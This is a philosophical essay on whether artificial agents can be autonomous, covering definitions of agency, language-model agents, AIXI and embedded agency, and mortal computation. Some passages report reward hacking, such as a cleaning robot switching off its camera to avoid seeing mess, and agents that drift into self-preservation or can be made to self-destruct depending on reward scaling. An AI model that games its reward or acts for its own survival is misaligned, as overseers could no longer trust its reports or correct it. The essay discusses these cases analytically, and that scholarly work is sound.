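# Autonomy in artificial agents: whether it requires a body, means of action and values of its own

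## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

Autonomy, from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), is the capacity of a person, an organism or a machine to govern itself. Philosophers apply the word to people who act on their own principles, engineers apply it to cars, weapons and programs that work without anyone steering them, and biologists apply it to living cells. Some of the disagreement over whether an artificial system could be autonomous arises because people have different properties in mind. But people also disagree about what autonomy requires. Some philosophers, biologists and AI researchers hold that an algorithm (a procedure that a computer can follow step by step) cannot be autonomous by itself. They think an autonomous agent has to be a physical system that can act on the world and keep itself going, and that how things turn out has to matter to it. Their opponents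 think software can be autonomous if it has a suitable environment and suitable goals.

A robot vacuum cleaner is a convenient test case for what counts as an autonomous machine. It crosses the floor, steers around chair legs, and returns to its dock to charge when its battery runs low. Nobody has to tell it when to turn or be at home while it works.

### Three senses of the word

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it has task autonomy, the ability to carry out a given task without human direction while doing it. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as the ordinary usage in AI, where an autonomous machine functions properly without direct human intervention. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give the example of the self-driving laboratory, a robotic platform whose AI system works for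 long stretches without human feedback, generating hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and using the results to form new hypotheses. There is probably no single scale of task autonomy, because a system can be very flexible in abstract activities and quite helpless at basic behaviour, or the other way round (*Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, 2016).

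Philosophers usually mean something more demanding, which is self-government. An autonomous being, in this sense, sets the goals or rules by which it acts. Spiegel reports their complaint that the engineers' usage blurs autonomy with automaticity, since an automaton also moves by itself but follows a programme that somebody else gave it. By that standard the vacuum cleaner is an automaton. It may work out its own route, but it does not decide whether to clean, just as the Mars rover in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's example does not decide whether to explore. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, which is choosing one's actions under goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, which is setting one's own goals and values.

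The line between weak and strong autonomy is less sharp than the names suggest. Spiegel observes that learning algorithms operate much more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose an intermediate standard, under which an agent's conduct is authentically its own if it stems from what that particular individual has experienced and learned. They deliberately do not require the agent to be alive or conscious. A vacuum cleaner that has mapped a particular flat and changed its routes accordingly perhaps has a trace of autonomy in this sense.

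Another kind of autonomy, constitutive autonomy, belongs to a system whose own activity produces and maintains its parts and processes. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), a work on simple forerunners of the living cell, attributes behavioural autonomy to both robots and organisms but constitutive autonomy only to organisms, because a cell continually synthesises its own body while a robot is designed by someone else. Matter and energy still flow through a constitutively autonomous system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) identifies its distinctive feature as a closed loop of dependence within that open flow: the processes produce the structures that channel them.

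The vacuum cleaner recharges itself, which may look like a degree of self-maintenance, but the current doesn't replace its worn brushes, and somebody else pays for the electricity. After a month with a flat battery, the machine would still be intact and could be recharged and run again, whereas a cell whose metabolism stops for good falls apart because nothing else holds it together.

So a system can have one of the three properties and lack another. A self-driving laboratory has a great deal of task autonomy but no constitutive autonomy. A bacterium makes and repairs itself, yet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that its behaviour is authentically its own, arguing that a single-celled organism's reaction to light seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on anything it has lived through.

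### Whose agenda?

All three senses presuppose an agent, meaning something that acts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a minimal definition of an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. An effector is any part or channel through which an agent changes its surroundings, such as the vacuum cleaner's wheels and brushes or a program's connection to a bank.

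Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that Russell and Norvig's definition excludes very little. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input, and receiving input counts as sensing and producing output as acting, then every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig might have accepted this, since they meant the notion to be a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing them into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser wanted a narrower class, so they defined an autonomous agent as a system within and part of an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in such a way that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again.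 A spell checker that runs on command fails for the same reasons, but one that runs continuously and corrects text as it is typed might well pass.

The thermostat also meets the definition, because it continually senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge this and accept it as the kind of odd case that arises at the edge of any definition. The thermostat's agenda can come from its designer, since they allow that an agent's goals may be "designed in by some other agent". In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) explains that every agent needs built-in or evolved sources of motivation, which he calls drives, and that the thermostat's single drive, to keep the temperature within a range, is hardwired.

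That makes the agenda the thermostat's own in the sense that the mechanism pursuing it is inside the thermostat. "Own" could also mean that the agenda originates with the system, or that the system has something to gain or lose by it. The thermostat's agenda is not its own in either of these senses, because the householder turns the dial and the cold bothers only the householder. The thermostat still meets the definition because the definition doesn't specify which sense of "own" applies. This ambiguity does no harm for Franklin and Graesser's purpose, which was to mark off the broadest class of agents so that others could subdivide it, but it means their definition cannot settle any question about self-government.

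### Agency on the model of a living cell

To close the gap, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, collected the definitions then current, including the two above. They found that these shared the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. From this they drew three conditions, each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

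Individuality means that the system itself marks the boundary between what belongs to it and what does not. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent were an individual only in that way, each would need an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what passes between it and its surroundings. This turns out to be hard to pin down. One might look at who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still acting. One might look for statistical influence, but for most of the way down a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it are in the grip of the same forces. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation. Write $S$ for the state of the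 system, $E$ for the state of the environment and $Q$ for the conditions under which the two interact:

$dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)$

$dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)$

$\Delta p = H_T(S)$

The upper two equations are symmetrical. Each side changes in a way that depends on both, so nothing identifies either side as the agent. The asymmetry is in the bottom line, where $p$ stands for some of the conditions in $Q$. During a certain interval $T$, the system's own state changes these conditions of the interaction. The diver's muscles do this at the edge of the cliff, and after that gravity takes over. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the formalism is incomplete, since the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable.

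Normativity means that the system regulates the interaction by a norm it generates, and can therefore succeed or fail. Planets do not meet this condition, because they cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremor, but the tremor is not an action because none of the person's own norms regulates it. Norms are also not enough without asymmetry. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need sets the standard, but the mother is the one acting.

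Barandiaran and colleagues build on these conditions by defining an organisation that could produce all three. They define an agent as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain it. Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism produces its components and the membrane around them, which gives it individuality. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad because of what its metabolism needs, regardless of what an observer thinks. It climbs the sugar gradient by changing the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it.

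The thermostat does badly by comparison on the three conditions of individuality, normativity and asymmetry. Removing the switch leaves the temperature sensor unharmed, and whether the boiler is part of the system depends on where an observer draws the boundary. The thermostat's norm is the target temperature, which a person sets on the dial. It comes closest on asymmetry, since it turns the heating on and off, but Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition of the other two, so strictly it fails that condition too. They also rule out, as models of agency, systems that only optimise some function fixed from outside.

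A language-model agent is a harder case. A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. An agent adds software that lets the model keep notes, make plans and use tools such as a web browser or a programming console. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to such systems in *Transforming Agency*. They find no individuality, because people outside keep the system running and it is unclear what the individual would be: the text going in, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. They reach much the same conclusion about normativity, because training reduces an error measure unrelated to the system's own upkeep, and the system does not risk decay if it does the wrong thing. They add that a model does not detect its mistakes unless a prompt makes it check. This is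 weaker evidence than the rest, since they acknowledge that newer "reasoning" models have such self-checking built in. They concede some asymmetry, because although a bare model only reacts to prompts, a model that writes its own intermediate plans and reads them back partly determines what it will react to next.

Better performance would not change the result on individuality or normativity, and opponents will object to this. Barandiaran and Almendros fairly describe the rival view, functionalism, which defines mental properties by what a system's internal states do. When you take an umbrella because the newspaper forecasts rain, a functionalist cares about the inference, and a language model can make the same inference and send you a message to take the umbrella. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who counts systems that act without external control as agents, calls such models "agency without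 intelligence". To these opponents, the three conditions can seem to be based on a bacterium, which would guarantee that a bacterium meets them.

The charge is not quite fair, because Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might also meet the conditions. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, agrees, and expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever makes one, would be functionally indistinguishable from an organism but not alive. A norm's outside origin also can't be disqualifying in itself, since that would rule out people brought up by parents and teachers. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for social norms as long as the individual adopts them and is then affected by its success or failure in meeting them. On their account, a language-model agent is not affected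 in this way, and whether this means that its goals are really someone else's remains in dispute.

### The argument in five premises

The view that an algorithm cannot be autonomous by itself draws on all of this material. Set out in full it is an argument with five premises, a reconstruction that no single author need hold whole:

1. An algorithm in the abstract does nothing.
2. Acting takes effectors.
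3. An autonomous agent acts for the sake of states of affairs that it values.
4. Valuing needs something that registers value and moves the agent to act, as feelings do in animals.
5. A system that others must keep running is autonomous only as long as they do so.

If all five premises are true, an autonomous agent is an algorithm running in a physical system, with effectors, something that does the job of feelings, and the means to keep itself in operation. The argument concerns self-government and constitutive autonomy, not task autonomy, which the vacuum cleaner has whether or not premises 3 to 5 are true. It is hard to assess partly because some premises seem to be about self-government and others about constitutive autonomy.

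People can accept some of the premises and reject others. Franklin requires sensors, actions and drives, so he accepts premise 2 and a weak version of premise 3. But he holds that software with no body in the usual physical sense can be intelligent if it is suitably coupled to its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues would require much more than premise 3 does, but their conditions don't include feelings.

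Premise 4 is the least familiar of the five, and two mechanisms are the obvious candidates for the part it describes. One is homeostasis, which keeps internal variables near set values, as the human body does with its temperature and blood sugar. A deviation triggers a response that reduces it, such as sweating, shivering or hunger. The vacuum cleaner has a crude version that regulates only its battery charge. A household thermostat uses the same kind of feedback, but it regulates the temperature of a room rather than its own internal state.

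The other candidate is reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions and after each one receives a number, the reward, set by a designer's formula or a person's rating. The system gradually changes how it chooses actions in order to increase the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less: $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a vacuum cleaner earned 1 point for every patch of dirt it cleaned and lost 100 for running out of battery in the middle of the room. After enough trials it would probably turn back in time, even though nobody had written a rule for when to do so. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that developers train language models in a similar way, by having people rate outputs and making the highly rated ones more likely.

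Franklin thinks reinforcement arises inside the agent, when an action brings it closer to satisfying a drive, and is not handed out by the environment. In humans and many animals, he says, the mechanism includes pleasure and pain. If he is right, reward in a machine and feeling in an animal share at least a role, though they may share nothing else. A defender of premise 4 could take this as a sign either that machines already have what the premise requires or that the role alone is not enough.

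Premise 5 requires less than it may seem to. It allows a machine that depends on others to be autonomous for the time being, and it does not require a system to make its own parts. It is nearly true by definition, or even too generous, as a claim about constitutive autonomy. But it needs an argument as a claim about self-government, because a patient on a ventilator depends entirely on other people and a power supply and can still decide to refuse treatment.

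## Can an algorithm be autonomous apart from the machine that runs it?

Whether Premise 1, that an algorithm in the abstract does nothing, is an objection to autonomous software depends on what "algorithm" means, because people use the word for several things. The vacuum cleaner's method for getting back to its dock, say a rule for finding the shortest path through a map, is a mathematical object. It has no location or date, and nobody can switch it off. The program text is that method written in a programming language, which somebody could store on a chip or print out. The running process is the processor carrying out the instructions, which changes voltages and turns the wheels. The hardware is the processor, memory and wiring, which would still be there if the machine were running another program or none.

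Premise 1 is nearly trivial if it is about the mathematical object. The shortest-path rule does nothing, just as the number seven does nothing, and people who think software can be autonomous have no reason to deny this. The printout in the drawer does nothing either. But the running process is a physical event with physical effects, so the dispute has to be about that. Both sides agree that a process needs some hardware. They disagree about whether its autonomy depends only on which algorithm it follows and what it is connected to, or also on what the hardware is like.

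An engineer can pause a process, save its state to disk and resume it on a different computer, so the process can seem separate from any machine. If two machines run the same algorithm with the same sensors and effectors, a functionalist will probably say that both are autonomous or neither is, while someone who thinks the hardware matters can say that only one is.

### What it takes to run an algorithm

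The functionalist's answer assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm a machine is running. Philosophers say that a physical system *implements* an algorithm when its state changes follow that algorithm. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy.

Suppose an algorithm only alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because heat and radiation keep changing it slightly. We can call its states over four seconds $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$, and define "A" as "$p_1$ or $p_3$" and "B" as "$p_2$ or $p_4$". By that definition the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, and so has run the algorithm. Putnam's method also works for longer algorithms. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him must contain some pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the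 time. If Putnam and Searle are right, a rock runs a robot vacuum cleaner's navigation program as well as the vacuum cleaner does, and nobody could explain a machine's autonomy by citing its algorithm.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the trick only matches what the rock happened to do. A system implements an algorithm only if it *would* also have gone into the right next state from any other state, and with any other input, that the algorithm allows. If you carry the vacuum cleaner into another room, the process works out a different route, but nothing about the rock determines what it would have done with a different input.

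Chalmers noticed that this requirement is too weak by itself, since any object containing a clock and a dial could meet it for every algorithm that takes no input. He therefore added that if the algorithm's state has several components, distinct parts of the physical system must correspond to them and affect one another as the algorithm specifies. In the vacuum cleaner, some memory cells hold the battery level and others hold the position on the map, and a change in the first alters what the machine does with the second. Rocks don't have parts organised like that. Philosophers still argue about exactly which constraints to add, but some causal condition of this kind seems to be enough to avoid the conclusion that a rock runs every algorithm.

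A process can't be separated from its machine, because which process it is depends on how the hardware would behave in circumstances that may never arise. But this dependence concerns only the pattern of causes and effects, which either transistors or neurons could supply.

### An ideal agent with nothing to run on

The most complete formal description of an ideal agent leaves implementation out altogether. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it outputs an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. At step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps, it chooses

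$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that might be the agent's environment. $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and it takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far count, and each gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one, which expresses the preference for simple explanations mathematically. The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the end. On the left, sums and maxima alternate for each future step. The sums average over what the environment might return, and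 the maxima pick the best action. AIXI takes the first action of this plan, observes what happens and calculates again.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable. Hutter acknowledges this as the model's major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He thought then that a program could at least approximate AIXI's choices through better and better guesses. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this is false, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value, and the guesses may then never settle on one. A program can, however, find the choices of a version of AIXI that accepts any action close enough to the best. Theorists still use AIXI as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes it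 as the upper bound of a general measure of machine intelligence, while acknowledging that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

AIXI's designer fixes a finite list of possible actions and a finite list of possible percepts, and the agent and its environment interact only through these. The procedure for choosing actions is outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and compare it to somebody playing a video game. The player looks at the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can directly alter the player's brain.

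That would be harmless if the agent were outside its world. But suppose a computer runs some approximation of AIXI, and an anvil hangs above it. In the formula, the actions are inputs to $U$, and no program $q$ computes them. A hypothesis can therefore include any effect of the falling anvil on observations and rewards, but no effect on how the next action is chosen, because the next $\max$ is still in the formula after the anvil lands. Critics call this the anvil problem. Such an agent might drop the anvil on its own computer because it cannot represent the computer as the source of its choices.

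The mismatch in computing power is a further obstacle, because AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated in this way. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with two agents. If one AIXI's environment includes another AIXI, the true description of that environment is not among the hypotheses the first can consider.

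The agent theorists Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant named the general problem *embedded agency*. A real agent is part of its world, so it has no fixed boundary for inputs and outputs to cross. It is smaller than the world it has to model, it can alter itself, and it consists of parts that may end up working against each other. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, divides the task in two. The agent has to use its senses to infer what kind of universe contains and computes it, and it has to learn to achieve complicated goals in that universe.

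### Giving the agent a death

The smallest repair leaves AIXI's formula alone and reinterprets part of it. Some of the programs $q$ stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can pick out in advance all the ones that will. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next percept may therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the missing part is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

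$L_\mu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \mu(e \mid h, a)$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the action just taken, $e$ a possible next percept and $\mu$ the environment. Death means that no percept arrives. The agent then cannot act, because its policy only specifies what to do after receiving a percept. Martin and colleagues proved that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly as it would treat entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0.

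In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can usually add the same number to every reward without changing which behaviour is best. That doesn't work here, because death stays at 0 when the other rewards move. Suppose a designer gives an ideal vacuum cleaner, one that knows how its environment works, a reward between 0 and 10 at every step. It will avoid any action that is certain to destroy it, provided it can earn something by carrying on. If the designer subtracts 11 from every reward, clean floors still rank above dirty ones, but every reward is now negative, so the machine will try to destroy itself, for instance by driving down the stairs. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that death is the worst outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. They tentatively suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, so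 that a machine would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so.

Self-preservation of this sort is not good evidence that the agent has anything at stake, because it depends on where someone set the zero point of the reward scale. An agent could protect itself very competently while meeting premise 3 only in the weak sense of having a number to maximise.

AIXI is also bad at learning that it is mortal. Suppose two hypotheses agree about everything except that the first includes a 10% chance of death at each step and the second includes none. Each time the agent survives, the second gains weight relative to the first because it gave survival a higher probability. After twenty steps, the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second has fallen to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its starting value, even if the first is true. Only the agent's death would count in favour of the first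 hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that in the long run AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it takes falls to zero, whatever the real risk. AIXI can keep believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it only if it never jumps.

Hutter has since come to doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and they offer another interpretation, on which the shortfall represents total ignorance about what comes next. The choice between the interpretations can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step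 $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. On the death interpretation, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth

$2 \left( \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots \right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$

so the agent plays safe. If the shortfall is ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst reward that the environment can give, it fills the gap with rewards of 1. That adds another 2/3, which brings action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that pessimism about the unknown is justified either, and they leave open whether some other rule would be better.

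On either interpretation, the anvil problem is only partly solved. An agent that expects its percepts to stop when the anvil falls will avoid the anvil if its rewards are positive. But it still cannot represent an anvil that only damages the machine's memory, leaving it running but making bad choices.

### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, made a more thorough repair in two steps. They first let the agent share its computer memory with the environment, so that events there could alter it. Then they let the environment carry out all of the agent's computations as well. They had already explored mortality in this sense in 2011, with agents whose code the environment could read and overwrite, and had found that a reward-seeking agent would in reasonable circumstances behave just like one whose only aim was to survive. In a later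 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau remarks that people who work with robots know quite well that the real world is not dualist. He starts with a realistic environment and a block of memory on some computer in it. The agent's behaviour is whatever follows when the environment runs the contents of that block.

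This removes the imaginary player outside the game, but Wyeth and Hutter object that when the agent is only some bits on the environment's tape, the theory assumes so little that it may not be a useful account of intelligence. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found a different problem in a model where an agent reasons by formal logic about later versions of itself. Under one natural approach, the agent can put off an important task forever, because it proves that its successor will do the task and so it need not act now. Its successor proves the same thing about the next one.

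Other repairs stay closer to AIXI. MIRI researchers gave both the agent and its possible environments access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what machines with access to the same device will do. The agent's hypotheses can then describe the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underrated, though its agent still has unlimited computing power, which no embedded agent has. They also examined the most direct modification, which they call joint AIXI, where the agent treats its own actions as further data for the same laws to explain. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns that an environment is simply returning the bit the agent has just output, a pattern a person would spot at once. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those sequences. If the predictor's probabilities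 are rescaled to add up to 1, it does learn any environment that contains no randomness.

AIXI is a poor model of an autonomous agent because its definition leaves out the machine that runs it, a reason close to premise 1. But the repairs all change either what the agent can represent or what its environment can do to it. None of them requires the hardware to be alive or of any particular kind. An agent that correctly models the computer it runs on, and can be damaged through it, could be software on ordinary servers.

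### Whose temperature?

Demski's collaborator Sahil doubts that modelling the hardware comes that easily. In his thought experiment, you are lying in bed trying to get comfortable. You kick off a blanket, open the window and turn the heating down. Without your noticing, an alien superintelligence scans you and your surroundings, molecule by molecule, and runs a perfect simulation of them on its computer. If the computer overheats, it will fail and the simulated you will cease to exist. But the simulated you doesn't know this and keeps adjusting simulated blankets to regulate a simulated body.

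Sahil thinks this shows a break in grounding, the connection between an agent's internal states and the things outside it that they are about. The simulated person's thoughts about temperature are now about simulated temperature, and the temperature their survival depends on plays no part in their thinking. He attributes the break to the fact that the same computation can run on many kinds of hardware, which is also what makes computation so useful. He expects language models to have the same problem and to be too "stuck in simulation" to take much part in their own defence.

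Demski replies that you could tell the simulated person that they are simulated. They would then have two ideas of brain temperature, one for the simulated room and one for the processor, and could become interested in the alien's cooling system. They might even work out the truth unaided, unless the deception was flawless. Others have replied that nothing is wrong with the simulated person's drives. If the simulated room gets too cold, the simulated cells will die, and before that the person will feel cold and reach for a blanket.

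This second reply is correct, but Sahil can accept it, because his complaint is about what the drives are directed at, not whether they work. Demski's reply is more damaging. Sahil accepts that the simulated person could learn to look after the computer and claims only that this is difficult, so he and Demski disagree about how difficult it is. Sahil thinks it is hard because information is easier to pass on than concern. We know from physics that we consist of atoms, yet we don't start to care which atoms we have. Demski answers that reinforcement learning has a channel for information and another for concern, which is the reward.

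The story also relies heavily on deception. A person asleep in a room filling with carbon monoxide will pull up the blanket and do nothing about the gas, because the human body can't sense it. People learned about the danger and installed detectors. So an agent with a biological body can also regulate the wrong variable, and it can also correct this by learning about the problem. Conversely, many laptops regulate real heat by slowing their processors when the chip gets hot. Running on a computer therefore doesn't by itself cut a process off from the physical conditions it depends on, though no one would call the laptop's response concern. Sahil's prediction about language models is a better test than the story, and it concerns what engineers will find hard to do rather than what software can be.

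### Storms and sums

Simulated warmth doesn't heat anything. Searle made this point about computers in general, with the example that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. The usual answer is that some properties do survive simulation. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess. According to Chalmers, a property survives if having it is only a matter of having the right pattern of causes and effects among one's parts. Adding meets this condition, but wetness doesn't because it also requires water.

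Simulating task autonomy clearly produces real task autonomy, since a process that steers a real vacuum cleaner is actually steering it. Simulating constitutive autonomy seems not to produce the real thing. A simulated cell makes only simulated membrane, which does nothing to maintain the computer, and the computer would work just as well if the simulated cell died. Some biologists, including Johannes Jaeger, go further and hold that no algorithm can fully capture the organisation of a living thing. Self-government is disputed. Functionalists think that setting one's own goals is a matter of causal pattern, which a simulation could reproduce. Anyone who disagrees has to name a physical ingredient that self-government needs and a simulation lacks.

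### Mortal computation

Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that real motivation requires "mortal" computation, a term Geoffrey Hinton popularised for information processing in which the software is lost if the hardware is destroyed. In the strong form Kiefer has in mind, the physics of the hardware must directly *be* the agent's thinking. He holds that this is both necessary and sufficient for an agent to be motivated in the way living things are.

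His argument starts from a difference between knowing and wanting. He thinks knowledge is cheap, because any lasting mark can store information for something able to read it. Wanting is different because a desire produces action from within. In living things, he says, the source of this inner activity is entropy, roughly the spread of states that a system might be in. A living body is always fluctuating, and its structure channels the fluctuations into behaviour. Physicists write the free energy of a system as

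$F = U - TS$

where $U$ is its internal energy, $T$ its temperature and $S$ its entropy. Physical systems held at a steady temperature tend to lower $F$, which they can do by losing energy or by gaining entropy. Some neuroscientists describe the brain as minimising a quantity of the same form, which measures how badly its beliefs fit its sensory input. Kiefer's mortal computer is one in which the two quantities coincide. On the strictest version they are identical except for the units, so that when the physical state becomes more uncertain, the agent's belief becomes more uncertain too, and these are one change and not two.

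A digital computer works in the opposite way. Each transistor has to be clearly on or off, and engineers work hard to keep random fluctuations from affecting the computation. Fluctuations large enough to matter would crash the simulated agent rather than make it slightly less certain. Kiefer compares digital code to a sign made of flaming letters. The message is in the shape, which is imposed from outside, and any other bright material would work as well as fire. A simulated agent's activity therefore comes from its program, not from any liveliness of its own, and Kiefer concludes that it has no motives.

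Kiefer also points to what researchers call reward hacking. A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess may learn to avoid looking at messy rooms or to switch off its camera. People do something similar when they take drugs, but he thinks a person has grounds to stop and a pure reward-maximiser does not. People can also change what drives them, by altering their habits or by meditating. A digital agent could rewrite its reward function, but only if its current one rewarded doing so, and it would still have no motive to change the fixed program underneath.

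This evidence only weakly supports a claim about hardware. Reward hacking happens because the designer rewarded the wrong thing, and an analogue machine that maximised the same reward would presumably switch off its camera too. Human addiction is a similar failure, and humans are mortal computers if anything is. Kiefer raises the objection that people who set out to change their desires are guided by desires they already have. He answers that the results often go beyond anything they had in mind, but a learning program can also develop habits that neither it nor its designer foresaw. And if every digital agent has a bottom layer it cannot rewrite, humans have one too, since nobody can change the laws of physics.

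A functionalist can accept everything Kiefer says about transistors. Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, was not writing about Kiefer, but he gives functionalists the distinction they need, between conditions that enable our kind of mind and constraints on any possible mind. Perhaps brains use thermal noise because it is already there and takes no effort to produce. Kiefer himself observes that digital computers have to do extra work to produce random numbers. Using thermal noise would then be an efficient way to be a flexible and exploratory agent, but not necessarily the only one. Wolfendale also separates three things that bodies do for our thinking. They physically realise it, connect it causally to an environment, and give it an immediate practical grip on that environment. In human beings these come together, but he sees no reason why they must,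 and he thinks that even a virtual avatar could be a body that somebody lives in.

Kiefer could reply that a program's random numbers are not really random, since the same starting value always produces the same series. He mentions the suggestion that hardware that generates true randomness would be a first step towards mortal computation, but only a first step, because in living things the variability pervades the whole system. Digital machines do suppress noise, and it is a plausible biological hypothesis that living bodies exploit it, but neither point implies that a digital agent lacks motives. To reach that conclusion, Kiefer also needs the claim that variability belongs to an agent only where changes in the physical medium are themselves changes in what the agent believes and wants.

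Kiefer argues against functionalism about finely graded beliefs on the grounds that, in a mortal computer, the entropy of the physical system fixes how uncertain the agent's beliefs are and also describes how the large-scale states relate to the small-scale ones. But this only describes how beliefs would work in a machine of that kind. A functionalist thinks that an agent is 70% sure of rain if something in it guides its actions in the way that being 70% sure would, and a number stored in memory may do this as well as a fluctuating voltage. Kiefer hasn't shown that a stored number fails to do this.

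He doesn't think that artificial agents are impossible, and he expects that computers which use physical noise to represent uncertainty could already have the right property on a small scale. He also admits that the property is very widespread and that even plankton have it. It therefore can't be what distinguishes a self-governing agent from a merely living one.

In a footnote, Kiefer considers whether our own universe might be a simulation. He says that his argument would still hold, because there would still be a difference within the simulation between living beings and simulated ones. But then we would have real motives even though a program was running us, as long as our minds stood in the right relation to the physics of our simulated world. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a bacterium, including thermal noise, would stand in the same relation to the physics of *its* simulated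 world. Kiefer would have to explain why this relation is enough for us but not for the bacterium, and it is hard to see what explanation he could give, except that ours is the world we live in.

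## Does an autonomous agent need a body, or only a means of acting?

When the vacuum cleaner's processor computes that the machine should turn left, the result is a number in memory. The machine doesn't turn until a motor controller converts that number into current and the wheels move. Similarly, a language model that produces the sentence "transfer £50 to the electrician" hasn't yet paid anyone. Another program has to recognise the sentence as an instruction and send it to a bank, whose computers then change two balances. Premise 2, that acting requires effectors, generalises from cases like these. It is hard to deny, provided that "effector" includes the payment interface as well as the wheels. Digital effectors are also indirectly physical, since the bank's balances are stored on a disk, but the agent using them doesn't have to own or move any of that machinery.

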